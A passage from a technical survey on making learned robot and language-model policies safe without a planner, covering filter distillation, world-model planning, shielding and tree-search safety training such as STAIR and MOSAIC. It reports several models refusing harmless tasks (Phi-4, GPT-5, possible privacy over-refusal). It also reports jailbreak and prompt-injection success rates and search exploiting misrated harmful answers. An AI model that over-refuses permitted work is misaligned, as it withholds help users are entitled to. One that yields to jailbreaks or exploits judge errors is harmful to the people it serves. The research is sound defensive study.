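Training with only a filter produced a worse unfiltered policy than training with no protection at all. The added reward accounts for nearly all of the improvement, while the filter mainly prevented collisions during training. The filter helped more when random disturbances affected the robot's movement. In that setting, policies trained with both the filter and the reward succeeded 91.7% of the time when tested without the filter, compared with 87.6% for those trained with the reward alone. Yang and colleagues also trained a humanoid robot with both. Without a filter, it walked around obstacles even when its commands led into them, and it climbed stairs 0.3 m high, where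 a policy trained without the method stumbled.

Gadipudi and colleagues used CBF-RL as their baseline. These are the results without the filter, for the double integrator with local sensing:

| Scene | Distillation: collisions; goals | CBF-RL: collisions; goals |
|---|---|---|
| 1 robot, 4 obstacles | 0%; 100% | 2.7%; 99.0% |
| 3 robots, 2 obstacles | 0%; 100% | 22.7%; 99.3% |
| 3 robots, 4 obstacles | 0%; 93.4% | 44.0%; 11.4% |

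With one robot, the methods perform similarly, which agrees with the original results. In a crowded crossing, every route passes near something, and Gadipudi and colleagues argue that the added reward therefore discourages every route. Even with the filter on, CBF-RL reached at most 13% of goals in the last scene.

The comparison is not entirely fair to CBF-RL, which Yang and colleagues developed for single robots and trained with PPO. The baseline instead used SAC, whose critic is especially prone to overvaluing proposals that the filter corrects. Gadipudi and colleagues tried three weights for the added reward, with one training run each, and the largest gave the fewest collisions. A larger weight might have reduced collisions further, but it probably would not have fixed the shortfall in goals reached.

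### What the policy inherits from the reference controller

A filter corrects a proposed action, so each distillation label depends on the reference controller that proposes the action as well as on the filter. A poorly chosen reference controller can teach the policy to get stuck. Suppose an obstacle stands exactly between a robot and its goal, and the reference controller always heads straight for the goal. At the edge of the safe region, the filter removes the forward motion, which is all the controller proposed, so the robot stops for good. *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria* (Reis, Aguiar and Tabuada, 2020) shows that such resting points can even attract the system from nearby states. A network that copied these labels perfectly would stay safe but never reach the goal.

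Gadipudi and colleagues therefore add a sideways component to the reference command near obstacles and other robots, always in the clockwise direction, so that two robots that meet head-on should both veer left and pass each other. But because the loss penalises any departure from the label, even a safe one, a robot may also learn to take the longer way round an obstacle, and a high loss does not prove that a policy is dangerous. In the audit, a CBF-RL policy had a higher loss than a SAC policy (1.46 against 0.94) but collided in 22% of episodes, while the SAC policy collided in all of them.

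The safety proof works with any reference controller, because it relies only on the filter's outputs satisfying the constraints. The reference controller mainly affects how well the robots do their task. Distillation alone cannot improve on the reference controller, so the full method also learns from reward. In the hardest training scene, reducing the weight on distillation from 50 to 10 raised the share of goals reached from 93.4% to 97.9%, still without collisions. With 16 robots, however, the same change raised the collision rate from 7.0% to 36.0%. A weight of 100 lowered it to 1.3%, and the robots still reached 99.6% of their goals. A heavier weight is therefore better if the team may grow after training.

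Improving the reference controller before distillation could avoid some of this trade-off. In *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters*, Chen, Mestres and colleagues (2026) tune a controller and its filter together for linear systems. In their simulations, this removed unwanted resting points while keeping the system safe. In *Learning Safe-by-Design Neural Network Controllers*, Zhao, Lee and colleagues (2026) train the controller and the filter's parameters together and build the constraints into the network, so it needs no quadratic program during operation. The network still has to evaluate the constraints, so this approach does not suit a robot that lacks the necessary measurements.

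A designer can also distill the filter as a separate component, which avoids tying the labels to one reference controller. In *Distilling Privileged Control Barrier Functions into RGB-Only Safety Filters*, Yoo, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a network that uses only camera images and the robot's speed to correct the commands of any navigation policy. The original filter used exact positions from a simulator. Across three policies and three scenes, an average of 53.0% of simulated runs were collision-free without a filter, compared with 91.5% with the original filter and 86.1% with the learned one. The learned filter must keep running because the policy itself does not become safer.

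Their copy also learned to be cautious from the original filter, which kept an extra margin in case a pedestrian changed speed or direction. When Yoo and colleagues removed that margin and trained a new copy, collisions with the pedestrian rose from 7.3% to 12.1% of runs for the original and from 10.8% to 15.3% for the copy. The copy learned this caution from the corrected commands alone, without receiving the pedestrian's velocity or the size of the margin.

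## Planning with a learned model of the world

A robot whose only sensor is a camera may have neither known dynamics nor a usable simulator. It can still use recorded experience to learn a world model, usually a neural network that takes an action and predicts the next state, the reward and the cost. Researchers call a chain of these predictions an imagined rollout.

An agent can plan with the model at every decision, using the predicted costs to choose its action without changing the policy. Alternatively, it can train the policy on rollouts simulated by the model, so that the predicted costs shape the policy network and the policy can later act without a search.

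### SafeDreamer, with and without a planner

*SafeDreamer* (Huang, Ji and colleagues, 2023) builds both designs on the same world model. The model compresses each camera image into a short code, predicts how the code will change, and uses the code to predict the reward and cost. Two critics estimate the reward and cost after the rollout ends.

The planning version chooses each action as follows:

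1. Sample 500 sequences of 15 actions around a current best guess.
2. Predict the cost of each sequence over the 15 steps and scale it up to a whole episode.
3. If enough sequences stay below the cost limit, discard the others and rank the safe ones by predicted reward. If too few do, rank all of them by lowest cost.
4. Move the guess towards the best sequences, repeat six times and carry out the first action.

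A variant ranks the safe sequences by reward minus weighted long-term cost. In both cases, the policy network trains on reward alone and only suggests sequences to the planner. Its training does not penalize hazards, so avoiding them depends on the planner.

The other version trains a safe policy on 15-step imagined rollouts. If Δ is the predicted cost minus the limit, training subtracts a penalty from the reward:

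penalty = λΔ + (μ/2)Δ², and afterwards λ ← λ + μΔ

The Lagrange multiplier λ adjusts as in CC-POMCP, and the squared term penalises large excesses more heavily. The trained policy still needs the world model's image encoder, but it does not search.

This policy was much safer than DreamerV3, which ignores cost and is the program SafeDreamer builds on. Each cell gives the average return, then the average cost per episode.

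| Task | DreamerV3 | SafeDreamer policy, no planner |
|---|---|---|
| Car racing (cost for skidding) | 775.1; 580.1 | 763.1; 0.04 |
| FormulaOne (cost for hitting barriers) | 32.2; 56.4 | 25.3; 0.43 |

In a traffic simulator, the policy reached its destination in all 10 test runs at an average cost of 2.2. A policy trained with a penalty in its reward arrived 72% of the time at a cost of 14.1. Training and testing used the same road, so this result is weak evidence of performance on other roads.

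The planner earned more reward than the policy among moving obstacles, perhaps because it could react to them as they moved. The policy did better at pushing a box, where the best strategy is to wedge the robot's head into a gap in the box. The planners had difficulty finding it in a limited number of short plans.

The cost limit in the camera tasks was 2 per episode, although the aim was zero. The cost model may predict a tiny positive cost even in a perfectly safe state, and an average error of 0.002 per step adds up to 2 over 1,000 steps. With a limit of zero, the planner might find no acceptable plan.

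### How errors grow with the horizon

Errors in predicted states can grow even faster, because each prediction starts from the previous one. They add up like the errors of a network that copies MPC. If each step adds an error of at most ε and the system multiplies existing errors by at most g, the total after n steps is at most

ε(1 + g + g² + … + gⁿ⁻¹) = ε(gⁿ − 1)/(g − 1)

With ε = 0.01 and g = 1.2, ten steps give 0.01 × (6.19 − 1)/0.2, or about 0.26.

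| Growth factor g | 3 steps | 10 steps | 15 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| 1.0 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| 1.2 | 0.04 | 0.26 | 0.72 |

If these figures are in metres, a plan must stay 26 cm from every hazard at its tenth step to allow for the error. A robot that needs this margin on both sides would treat a gap 50 cm wider than itself as closed. Replanning helps because the robot measures its position again after each action, and the prediction for the first step is off by only 1 cm. But the robot may still enter a corridor because the planner predicts an exit ten steps later that isn't there.

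For systems with random noise, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, derive a margin on the expected cost of an episode:

margin = ζ √d · T² · C_max / σ

Here ζ is the model's largest error in any of the d state variables, T is the horizon (the number of steps), C_max is the highest cost per step and σ is the size of the noise. The horizon is squared, as in the bound for a cloned policy, because an early error can affect every later step. With four variables, ζ = 0.001, σ = 0.1 and C_max = 1, the margin is 2 for ten steps, out of a possible total cost of 10. For 20 steps, it is 8 out of a possible 20. The formula assumes Gaussian noise. Under a weaker assumption, the amount of data the method needs would grow exponentially with the horizon.

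A short horizon keeps the margin small, but the planner must then rely on the critics to estimate more of the future. Huang and colleagues also tested a planner that had no critic and used the true simulator to look 15 steps ahead. It had trouble staying safe among moving obstacles, even though its predictions were exact.

### SPOWL and the choice between plan and policy

*Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (Latyshev, Gorbov and Panov, 2025) presents SPOWL, a program that plans only three steps ahead. SPOWL extends TD-MPC2 with several networks that predict immediate cost and several that predict long-term cost. It does not reconstruct the robot's observations.

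They found that no fixed cost limit worked throughout training. Early on, the policy is unsafe and predicted long-term costs are high, so a strict limit rejects nearly every plan and the agent explores very little. A loose limit allows many violations. For example, if the planner counts costs over only the next three steps, a limit of 1 could permit about 70 violations in a 200-step episode.

SPOWL therefore compares plans with its own policy. It samples several plans from the policy and averages their predicted reward and cost. A new plan qualifies only if its predicted reward is at least as high as that average and its predicted cost is no higher. The planner refines the qualifying plans with the most reward, or the policy's own plans if none qualify. Before acting, SPOWL compares the planned action with the policy's action and uses the planned one only if its predicted reward is at least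 as high and its predicted cost is no higher.

The policy trains alongside the planner on the same recorded data, with the same kind of penalty as SafeDreamer's policy. It learns about cost from the critics and doesn't copy the planner. The planner influences it mainly by determining which situations enter the data.

The tests used Safety-Gymnasium, a standard set of tasks in which simulated robots must reach goals or move objects while avoiding hazards. Each cell gives the return, then the cost per episode, after 5 million training steps.

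| Task | TD-MPC2 (ignores cost) | SafeDreamer | SPOWL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple robot, reach goals | 27.5; 52.3 | 12.0; 10.3 | 26.9; 1.5 |
| The same with more hazards | 27.4; 179.0 | 5.2; 0 | 13.7; 4.8 |
| Simple robot, press buttons | 33.4; 103.3 | 0.1; 0.3 | 10.0; 5.4 |
| Car, reach goals | 34.8; 51.2 | 6.6; 0 | 31.3; 1.0 |
| Four-legged robot, reach goals | 27.9; 72.6 | 1.1; 0 | 19.0; 0.3 |

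Like the parked delivery robot, SafeDreamer had zero costs here but hardly did the tasks. The comparison may understate what it can do, because Latyshev and colleagues gave every program distance readings and body measurements, while Huang and colleagues worked mainly with images. In their own two tests with such readings, Huang and colleagues reported that SafeDreamer achieved better reward and cost than the competing methods.

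The two groups also disagree about whether a model should learn to reconstruct its observations. Huang and colleagues found that reconstruction strongly affected how much SafeDreamer could reduce cost, while Latyshev and colleagues found that it lowered SPOWL's reward without making it safer. This may be because a model can ignore hazards in an image unless it learns to reconstruct them, whereas distance readings already describe the hazards.

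Latyshev and colleagues compared SPOWL with versions that used only the policy or only the planner. Planning worked well for the simple robot, whose movements are easy to predict. The policy learned faster on the four-legged robot, and planning caught up only near the end of training. In the box-pushing task, the combination did much better than either alone. The planner supplied over 60% of SPOWL's actions. Each of these versions apparently chose actions the same way throughout training, so the comparison does not show how SPOWL's policy would perform if the planner were switched off afterwards.

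Training can also be dangerous even when the final costs are low. In the first task, SPOWL's cost averaged 0.0133 per step over 5 million steps, or about 66,500 in total. That is roughly a quarter of TD-MPC2's total, but far too much for a real robot if each unit is a collision.

### Plans that exploit the model

A planner makes a model's errors more dangerous because it searches for the plan with the best prediction. Suppose 500 plans all have a true cost of 1, and the model's predictions are off by random, independent amounts with a standard deviation of 0.3. The lowest of the 500 predictions will be about 0.09 on average. With ten plans, it would be about 0.54, so searching more plans makes the planner underestimate the cost of its chosen plan by more.

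Crosby, Wang and colleagues saw this happen with a robot arm in *Back on Track* (2026). Their program monitors an existing policy and estimates how close it is to finishing its task. When progress stalls, a planner searches a learned model for a short correction and then returns control to the policy. In one task, the model predicted successful grasps of a thin wine bottle when the robot had not grasped it, and the robot sometimes knocked the bottle over.

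One way to limit how much a planner exploits errors in the learned model is to keep its search close to the recorded data. The planner starts from the policy's own proposal and varies it only in combinations that are common in that data. A ten-step plan, which takes 60 numbers to specify, could then vary in only 13 directions. On four tasks, the success rate was 80.9% with this restriction and 76.2% with generic smooth variations. The restriction reduces exploitation without eliminating it, and it also prevents the planner from finding a good action unlike anything in the data.

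Across ten tasks and 3,000 simulated trials, the corrections raised success from 72.6% to 81.5%. They prevented 369 failures and caused 102 others. On a real arm opening a lunchbox, success rose from 40% to 60%. The monitor raised an alarm in every real trial that failed, so the weakness was in the corrections. These results are not evidence of safety, because they measure only task success, and a trial that succeeded after a dangerous movement would still count as a success.

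The corrections also left the policy unchanged. Crosby and colleagues separately fine-tuned the original policy on its own successful runs, which raised its success rate on four tasks from 65.2% to 78.2% without a planner, close to the 80.9% achieved with corrections. If a designer can change the policy's weights, fine-tuning may provide much of the benefit without a planner.

Training a policy on imagined data does not avoid exploitation either, because the policy also learns whatever the model rewards. One replacement policy trained partly on imagined data succeeded in 7.3% of trials on a drawer task, compared with 57.0% for the original. Crosby and colleagues attribute the drop partly to the model's errors in predicting the drawer.

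### Requiring safety in several models

Models trained on the same data tend to make similar predictions where data is plentiful and different ones where it is scarce. A plan that exploits an error in one model will often look bad in another. Vignola and colleagues therefore accept a policy only if its expected cost is below the limit by at least the margin in all M sampled models.

The proof requires only one of the M models to be close to reality. If each has an independent probability p of being close, the probability that none is close is (1 − p)ᴹ. With 30 models, p must be at least about 9.5% for 95% confidence that one is close. But p can shrink exponentially as the number of state variables grows, so the proof can require an enormous number of models. Vignola and colleagues used 30 to match the amount of computation used by an earlier method.

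Those 30 were enough in two simulated tasks, swinging up a pendulum and a pole on a cart. The agent stayed within its limit in every training episode, while a version that checked only the average model exceeded it in both tasks. A small race car also learned to drive around a stack of tyres, starting from a policy and model based on recorded drives. Checking all the models kept the car within its limit, while checking only their average led to higher collision costs during training. These safety results apply only to expected cost.

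A cheaper form of pessimism uses one model and charges for its uncertainty. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, replace the predicted cost c with

c + λ‖σ(s, a)‖

where σ measures how uncertain the model is about the next state. Their agent also has a cautious fallback policy, obtained from old data or a rough simulator. Before each action, the program adds the cost so far to the pessimistic cost of taking the action and then following the fallback. Suppose the budget is 1, the agent has spent 0.4, and the predicted further cost is 0.3. If uncertainty adds 0.2, the total is 0.9 and the action goes ahead. If uncertainty adds 0.4, the total is 1.1 and the fallback takes over.

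The policy trains on imagined rollouts that end wherever the fallback would take over, and at that point it receives a pessimistic estimate of the reward the fallback would earn. The policy therefore learns to avoid triggering the fallback when it can earn more by staying in control. Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the expected cost stays within budget in every training episode. The proof assumes that the fallback is safe under every plausible model and that the uncertainty estimates cover the true dynamics. It applies only while the fallback is available.

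Too much pessimism can prevent learning. When Latyshev and colleagues trained SPOWL's cost critics towards the highest estimate in the group, the critics overestimated cost, and performance suffered. Training towards the lowest estimate led to dangerous violations, so they used the average.

### Shields and filters learned from imagined data

A learned model can also supply a shield, an approach that He, León and Belardinelli (2021) call latent shielding in *Do Androids Dream of Electric Fences?*. Their world model includes a classifier that labels predicted states as safe or unsafe. In a grid task, the shield simulates 20 two-step futures for the policy's proposed action. If too many contain an unsafe state, the shield tests the other actions, and if none looks safe, it picks an action at random.

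The classifier needs examples of unsafe states before it can recognise them. An untrained classifier might label every state unsafe and stop the agent from collecting the data that would correct it. He et al. therefore leave the shield off at first and introduce it gradually. In the grid task, the shield was fully on only after 30 episodes of 500 steps.

| Task | Violations per test episode: no shield | Latent shield | Violations in training: no shield | Latent shield |
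|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed grid | 2.25 | 0.30 | 2,306 | 1,262 |
| New grid every episode | 33.7 | 4.50 | 15,309 | 14,018 |
| Car near a cliff, unreliable controls | 0.54 | 0.18 | 158 | 92 |

The shield made the finished system much safer but prevented only 8% of the violations during training when the grid kept changing. An agent whose shield had access to the real game program had no violations in either grid, in training or testing. But that agent's world model made visibly worse predictions, possibly because it had no examples of unsafe states.

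Latent shielding can also make the policy itself safer. The agent receives a fixed negative reward whenever the shield intervenes or a violation occurs, similar to the penalty for blocked turns in Snake. The Snake agents still depended on their shield, and He and colleagues did not test their own policies without one.

*Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) reduces the need for new accidents by treating unfamiliar states as dangerous. Its method, Dyna-SAuR, trains a safety filter entirely on imagined rollouts. The filter receives a reward of 1 for each step that is safe and on which several models' predictions agree. If the rollout reaches a failure or a region where the predictions disagree, it ends with a penalty of 1/(1 − γ). This penalty equals the value of staying safe forever, which is 100 when γ = 0.99. A separate, smaller penalty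 discourages the filter from blocking more actions than necessary.

The control policy then trains with this filter in place, on both imagined and real data. The new data makes the models agree over a larger area, so the next filter can permit more. On a task of moving a cart while balancing a pole, each of ten training runs had at most one failure. On that task and on a simulated walking robot, Dyna-SAuR had at least a hundred times fewer failures than the methods it was compared with. These counts exclude any failures while collecting the initial data for the first model.

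Performance on the walking robot levelled off early, and Eisele and colleagues suggest that the trusted region grows too slowly when the state has many variables. An unprotected learner earned more reward on both tasks. The filter stayed on during the tests, so the low failure counts were achieved by the policy and filter together.

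## Training language models on safety-scored tree search

A language model is also a policy because it observes the text so far and chooses what to write next. Planning in text avoids one weakness of learned world models, because the next state is the old text with the new piece added. *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how tree search works in this setting. Each node is usually a partial chain of reasoning, each branch adds a step, and finished answers receive a score. The results can improve the current answer or serve as training data.

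Scoring answers for safety is the hard part. Wei and colleagues conclude that tree search works best where a program can verify the final answer, as in mathematics or coding. No program can verify that an answer is safe, so a language model has to judge it.

Ordinary safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests immediately. Jailbreaks, which disguise a harmful request as something innocent such as a film script, often get past this training. *STAIR* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) instead trains a model to examine the request step by step before it answers, and uses tree search to find good steps.

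### How STAIR works

1. **Format training.** GPT-4o, a larger model, writes step-by-step answers to nearly 20,000 prompts, about half of them concerning safety. The smaller model learns to imitate them.
2. **Search.** For each new prompt, the smaller model builds a tree over 200 iterations. It samples four possible next steps when it extends a node, and continues from one of them to a finished answer.
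3. **Scoring.** The same model rates each finished answer for helpfulness and safety. A formula combines the ratings, and the search passes the result back up the tree.
4. **Pairs.** The program selects pairs of steps that continue the same partial reasoning. One must have a clearly higher value than the other, and that value must also be high in itself.
5. **Preference training.** The model learns to make the better step more likely, relative to the worse one.
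6. **Repetition.** The improved model builds new trees from new prompts, for three rounds in all. This is a form of expert iteration.

Step 5 uses direct preference optimisation (DPO). If z⁺ is the better step and z⁻ the worse one, the loss is

−log σ( β log[ π(z⁺) / π_old(z⁺) ] − β log[ π(z⁻) / π_old(z⁻) ] )

Here π is the model in training, π_old is the model that built the tree, and σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss starts at 0.69. With β = 0.2, doubling the probability of the better step and halving that of the worse one lowers the loss to 0.56. ConstrainedZero's network could learn a probability for every action because there were few actions. A text has too many possible next steps to list, so STAIR trains the model by comparing the steps it sampled.

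### A score that ranks safety first

If H is helpfulness and S is safety, both between −1 and 1, the score is

R = S·H + 2S = S(H + 2)

H + 2 always lies between 1 and 3, so the sign of S determines the sign of R, and every safe answer scores above every unsafe one.

| Answer | H | S | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed harmful instructions | 0.9 | −0.8 | −2.32 |
| Vague harmful answer | −0.5 | −0.8 | −1.20 |
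| Refusal | −0.5 | 0.9 | 1.35 |
| Safe, helpful answer | 0.8 | 0.9 | 2.52 |

Helpfulness raises the score of a safe answer but lowers the score of a harmful one, because clear instructions make harm easier. The fractional safety values are illustrations. In the experiments, the model labels each answer safe (S = 1) or unsafe (S = −1).

Zhang and colleagues also wanted the search to work as usual when only one quality matters. For example, if every answer is fully safe, R is H + 2, and adding 2 doesn't change which answer is best. They prove that if the effect of H depends only on S, this requirement and the two-way effect of helpfulness limit the score to one family of formulas. They use the simplest formula in that family that also ranks every safe answer above every unsafe one.

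That priority applies to single answers, whereas the search ranks steps by the average score of the answers they lead to. Suppose one step always leads to the refusal in the table, and another leads to the safe, helpful answer 80% of the time and to the detailed harmful one 20% of the time. The second step averages 0.8 × 2.52 − 0.2 × 2.32 = 1.55, so it ranks above the refusal. It would still rank higher with a harmful share of up to 24%. STAIR therefore trades helpfulness against harm at a fixed rate, like a penalty in ordinary tree search, and does not limit the probability of a harmful answer.

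### What the training achieved

The main safety test used harmful requests from the StrongReject set, disguised by two jailbreak methods. GPT-4o graded how much harmful help each response gave, and the score is 1 minus that grade. The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B without search at answer time. The last column gives the share of general questions on which a judge preferred the model's answer to GPT-4's.

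| Stage | StrongReject | Toxic requests refused | Wins against GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.41 | 47.9% | 25.6% |
| After format training | 0.65 | 50.7% | 31.2% |
| After round 1 | 0.70 | 58.0% | 34.5% |
| After round 2 | 0.80 | 69.0% | 36.2% |
| After round 3 | 0.88 | 69.9% | 38.7% |

More than half of the improvement on StrongReject came from imitating GPT-4o, before any tree search. Asking the original model to reason step by step did not help (0.38). Reasoning ability alone was also not enough. Five models trained to reason mainly for other tasks scored between 0.30 and 0.44 against one of the jailbreak methods, while STAIR scored 0.79.

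The researchers then varied the training that followed the format stage:

| Further training | StrongReject |
|---|---|
| None | 0.654 |
| One round, imitating full answers | 0.622 |
| One round, pairs of full answers | 0.666 |
| One round, pairs of steps | 0.696 |
| First round's data, three times as many passes | 0.675 |
| All prompts in a single round | 0.734 |
| Three rounds | 0.880 |

With equal amounts of data, training on pairs of steps scored 0.03 higher than training on pairs of full answers. Three rounds of training scored 0.15 higher than a single round on all the prompts. The single round included the jailbreak prompts added in the later rounds, so those prompts do not explain its lower score. Rebuilding the trees with an improved model therefore mattered much more than comparing individual steps, at least after one round, the only point where the researchers compared the two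 kinds of pairs. The 0.03 difference could be partly chance, since the results have no margins of error.

All these variants learned from tree search, so they do not show whether simpler sampling would have worked as well. In *VisuoAlign*, Li, Zhao and Liu (2025) tested this for models that accept images, using tree search to build 10,000 training examples and adding risk checks at answer time. On one benchmark, jailbreaks succeeded 78% of the time against the original LLaVA-1.5-7B and 33% of the time against the full system. The full system's rate rose to 55% when random sampling replaced tree search, but only to 41% when the answer-time checks were left out, so most of the protection came from training. The full system took 1.52 seconds per question, compared with 0.31 for the original model.

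STAIR can also search at answer time. A second model, trained on pairs from the same trees, scores partial answers so that the program can keep the most promising ones. This raised the StrongReject score from 0.88 to 0.94, halving the gap to a perfect score of 1. Choosing the best of eight answers takes about eight times as much text generation for every question. The score without this search, 0.88, is the measure of transfer. Searching at answer time is a supplement for cases where the extra safety justifies the added computation.

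These tests could miss excessive caution. All four of STAIR's safety benchmarks reward refusal. One of them, XsTest, was designed to detect exaggerated caution, but the researchers used only its unsafe prompts. The model's wins against GPT-4 show that it did not refuse everything. However, its score on a test of handling private information fell from 0.80 after the first round to 0.74 after the third. Zhang and colleagues attribute a much larger drop in a competing method to refusals of harmless questions about privacy, and STAIR's model may have begun to refuse such questions too.

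### Whether to pass safety scores back up the tree

When a model reasons well but gives a dangerous answer, STAIR lowers the value of both the reasoning and the answer. In *PRISM*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) consider it wrong to penalise the good reasoning. Their method trains vision-language models to reason in four stages: analyse the question, describe the picture, consider the two together, and answer. GPT-4o scores every step for safety, but only helpfulness scores pass back up the tree, so each safety score applies only to its own step.

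They compared the two designs on Qwen2-VL. The middle columns give the share of attacks that succeeded.

| Training | JailbreakV | MIS (several images) | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format training only | 13.2% | 30.1% | 38.5 |
| Tree search, safety scores passed back | 5.1% | 11.0% | 43.1 |
| Tree search, safety scores kept local | 0.4% | 6.0% | 48.9 |

Keeping the scores local was better on every measure. Passing them back up the tree is still sound in principle, because an accurate description of a picture should lead to fewer dangerous answers over many continuations than a misleading one, and so rank higher. But PRISM samples only three candidates per step and runs at most 200 iterations per tree, which may leave the average scores too noisy.

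Local scores also suit this task because the request and the picture contain all the evidence of danger from the start. In Pommerman, by contrast, a judge that scored each step separately would miss the danger of placing a bomb unless it could predict the explosion. Propagating scores back up the tree therefore matters more when an agent's actions have delayed effects.

Li and colleagues also trained STAIR and PRISM on the same 1,000 examples. On the harder MIS questions, attacks succeeded 78.0% of the time against the untrained model, 33.2% against STAIR and 13.0% against PRISM. This comparison is weaker evidence about the scoring rule, because PRISM also has a stage for describing the picture, while STAIR was built for text.

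STAIR's experiments used models from 2024, and newer models may benefit less. On the harder MIS questions, PRISM reduced the success rate of attacks on Qwen2.5-VL from 64.2% to 6.3%, but helpfulness fell by 10 points. For the later Qwen3-VL, the success rate fell from 12.8% to 2.7% and helpfulness by 3.5 points.

### When the judge is wrong

STAIR's model rates its own answers, so it may miss the same dangers when rating an answer as when writing it. Under the formula, such a mistake can change the score a lot. If the model gives the detailed harmful answer in the first table a safety rating of 0.8 instead of −0.8, the answer's score rises from −2.32 to 2.32. When harmful answers are wrongly rated safe, the most useful ones get the largest undeserved rewards. Tree search makes the problem worse because it looks for high scores and can find answers that were misrated, just as a planner with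 a learned world model finds plans that exploit the model's errors.

The StrongReject results are somewhat reassuring because GPT-4o graded them, so STAIR's improvement was not measured only by its own judgments. For PRISM, Li and colleagues gave the judge human labels of the danger in each example. They also compared its preferences with those of three other models, and every pair of judges agreed on at least 88.5% of comparisons. However, this agreement does not prove that the judges are right, because models trained on similar data can make the same mistakes.

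A designer can make the score easier to check by building examples whose danger is known. *ThinkingGuard* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) pairs each dangerous image with a nearly identical safe one. In one example, a user asks how to get rid of flying insects, and the picture shows an alcohol-based insecticide near an open flame. Because the data identifies the element that makes the scene dangerous, the tree search can score each reasoning step on whether it finds that element. Training then transfers the best reasoning to a separate guard model. The guard needs no search, but like any filter, it works only while it is switched on.

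Even an accurate judge of text cannot observe harm, because the search ends when the answer is complete and the tree doesn't include what a person later does with the information. In Pommerman, by contrast, a planner can simulate a bomb exploding.

### From refusing requests to acting safely

The gap is wider for agents, which use tools to change files, send messages or control devices. Several guards therefore use a language model to predict the consequences of an action before the agent carries it out. *SafePred* (2026), for example, predicts immediate and delayed risks, and sends a risky action back to the agent for revision.

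Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, tested this idea on current models. The agent received no predictions, received them as advice, or had to revise any action that the predictions marked as unsafe. These are the scores out of 100 on a benchmark of digital office tasks:

| Model | Safety: no prediction | Advice | Blocking | Completion: no prediction | Blocking |
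|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 73.4 | 85.1 | 83.6 | 82.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 | 70.1 | 72.2 | 88.1 | 88.2 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 | 62.5 | 74.5 | 85.7 | 77.3 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 | 75.1 | 78.3 | 89.8 | 85.2 |

Blocking made all four agents safer here, but advice made two of them less safe. In simulated household tasks, blocking raised the share of tasks completed with confirmed safety from 20.4% to 33.0% for Gemini but lowered it for the other three agents. Blocking also used 6.3 times as many tokens (the units of text that a model processes) in the office tasks. To reduce computation, *DreamGuard* (2026) proposes replacing this kind of lookahead with a learned world model.

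Predictions became much less reliable further ahead, where lookahead should be most useful. Some of the safety gain remained even when Zhao and colleagues deliberately corrupted the predictions, so part of the benefit may come from making the agent reconsider, whatever the prediction is. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (2026) also reports that forcing agents to simulate outcomes can make them perform worse. A policy trained to reproduce such predictions would learn their errors too, but a model can learn to reconsider without copying those errors.

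Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Act or Refuse*, note that models which refuse a harmful request in conversation often comply when the same task becomes a series of tool calls. Their method, MOSAIC, trains an agent to plan, write a safety check if it sees a need for one, and then act or refuse. For each task, the agent makes four complete attempts. A judge compares every pair, and attempts that win more comparisons earn more reward.

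This method compares complete attempts rather than searching a tree, so it needs only a fresh start for each attempt. To branch in the middle of a task, a tree search would have to return the environment to exactly the same state each time, which is easy with text but may be impossible after an agent has sent a message. Branching is more practical for agents that only look up information. *COMPASS* (Shen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used tree search in training such agents, which lowered the average rate of harmful responses from 52.1% to 18.0% for Qwen2.5-7B.

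MOSAIC cut Qwen2.5-7B's score for harmful behaviour from 0.18 to 0.09, and the trained model refused 87% of harmful tasks. When Agarwal and colleagues removed the separate safety check and trained the model again, it refused only 59%. On Phi-4, which had been overcautious, the training reduced refusals of harmless tasks from 43% to 19%. But after training, attacks that planted malicious instructions in the user's prompt succeeded 28% of the time, up from 19%.

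Without any training, GPT-5 went from refusing none of the harmful tasks to refusing 91% when given only the instructions for MOSAIC and a way to refuse, but it also refused 24% of the harmless ones. The judge's preferences depended partly on the order of the two attempts, and the trained policies inherited this bias. Across six runs of the Qwen2.5-7B training with the same settings, the harm score ranged from 0.03 to 0.15.

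## Testing the policy without the planner and repairing what fails

A good training method does not guarantee a good policy, as the spread in MOSAIC's results shows, so a designer has to test each finished policy with the planner switched off.

### The test procedure

1. Switch off the planner and every filter, and run the policy under the conditions it trained in. It should choose actions as it will in operation, either by sampling or by always taking the most likely one.
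2. Change the conditions, at first one at a time. Bastani's balancing cart, for example, failed only when the test ran longer than the training episodes.
3. Start episodes in states close to danger, which ordinary runs may rarely reach.
4. Run the planner, and a policy trained without it, from the same starting states.
5. Record violations, return and computing time in every run.

The designer can use the return to detect policies that are safe only because they do nothing, and the computing time to measure the benefit of removing the planner. The comparisons in step 4 help locate the cause of a failure.

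| Policy alone | Planner | Policy trained without the planner | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| safe | safe | unsafe | the transfer worked |
| unsafe | safe | unsafe | the planner found safe actions, but the policy did not learn them |
| unsafe | unsafe | unsafe | the planner's model or horizon is inadequate, or no safe action exists |
| safe | safe | safe | the policy did not need the planner |

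The filter-distillation experiments of Gadipudi and colleagues follow most of this procedure. They tested three training runs in each setting, with 100 episodes per run. In the hardest training scene, robots using the distilled policy reached 93.4% of their goals and the filter itself reached only 95%, so distillation probably did not cause most of the misses. With sixteen robots instead of three, fewer than 1% of episodes contained a collision when starts and goals were random, compared with 7.0% when all the robots had to cross the middle of the arena. Testing only the random layout would therefore have overestimated the policy's safety.

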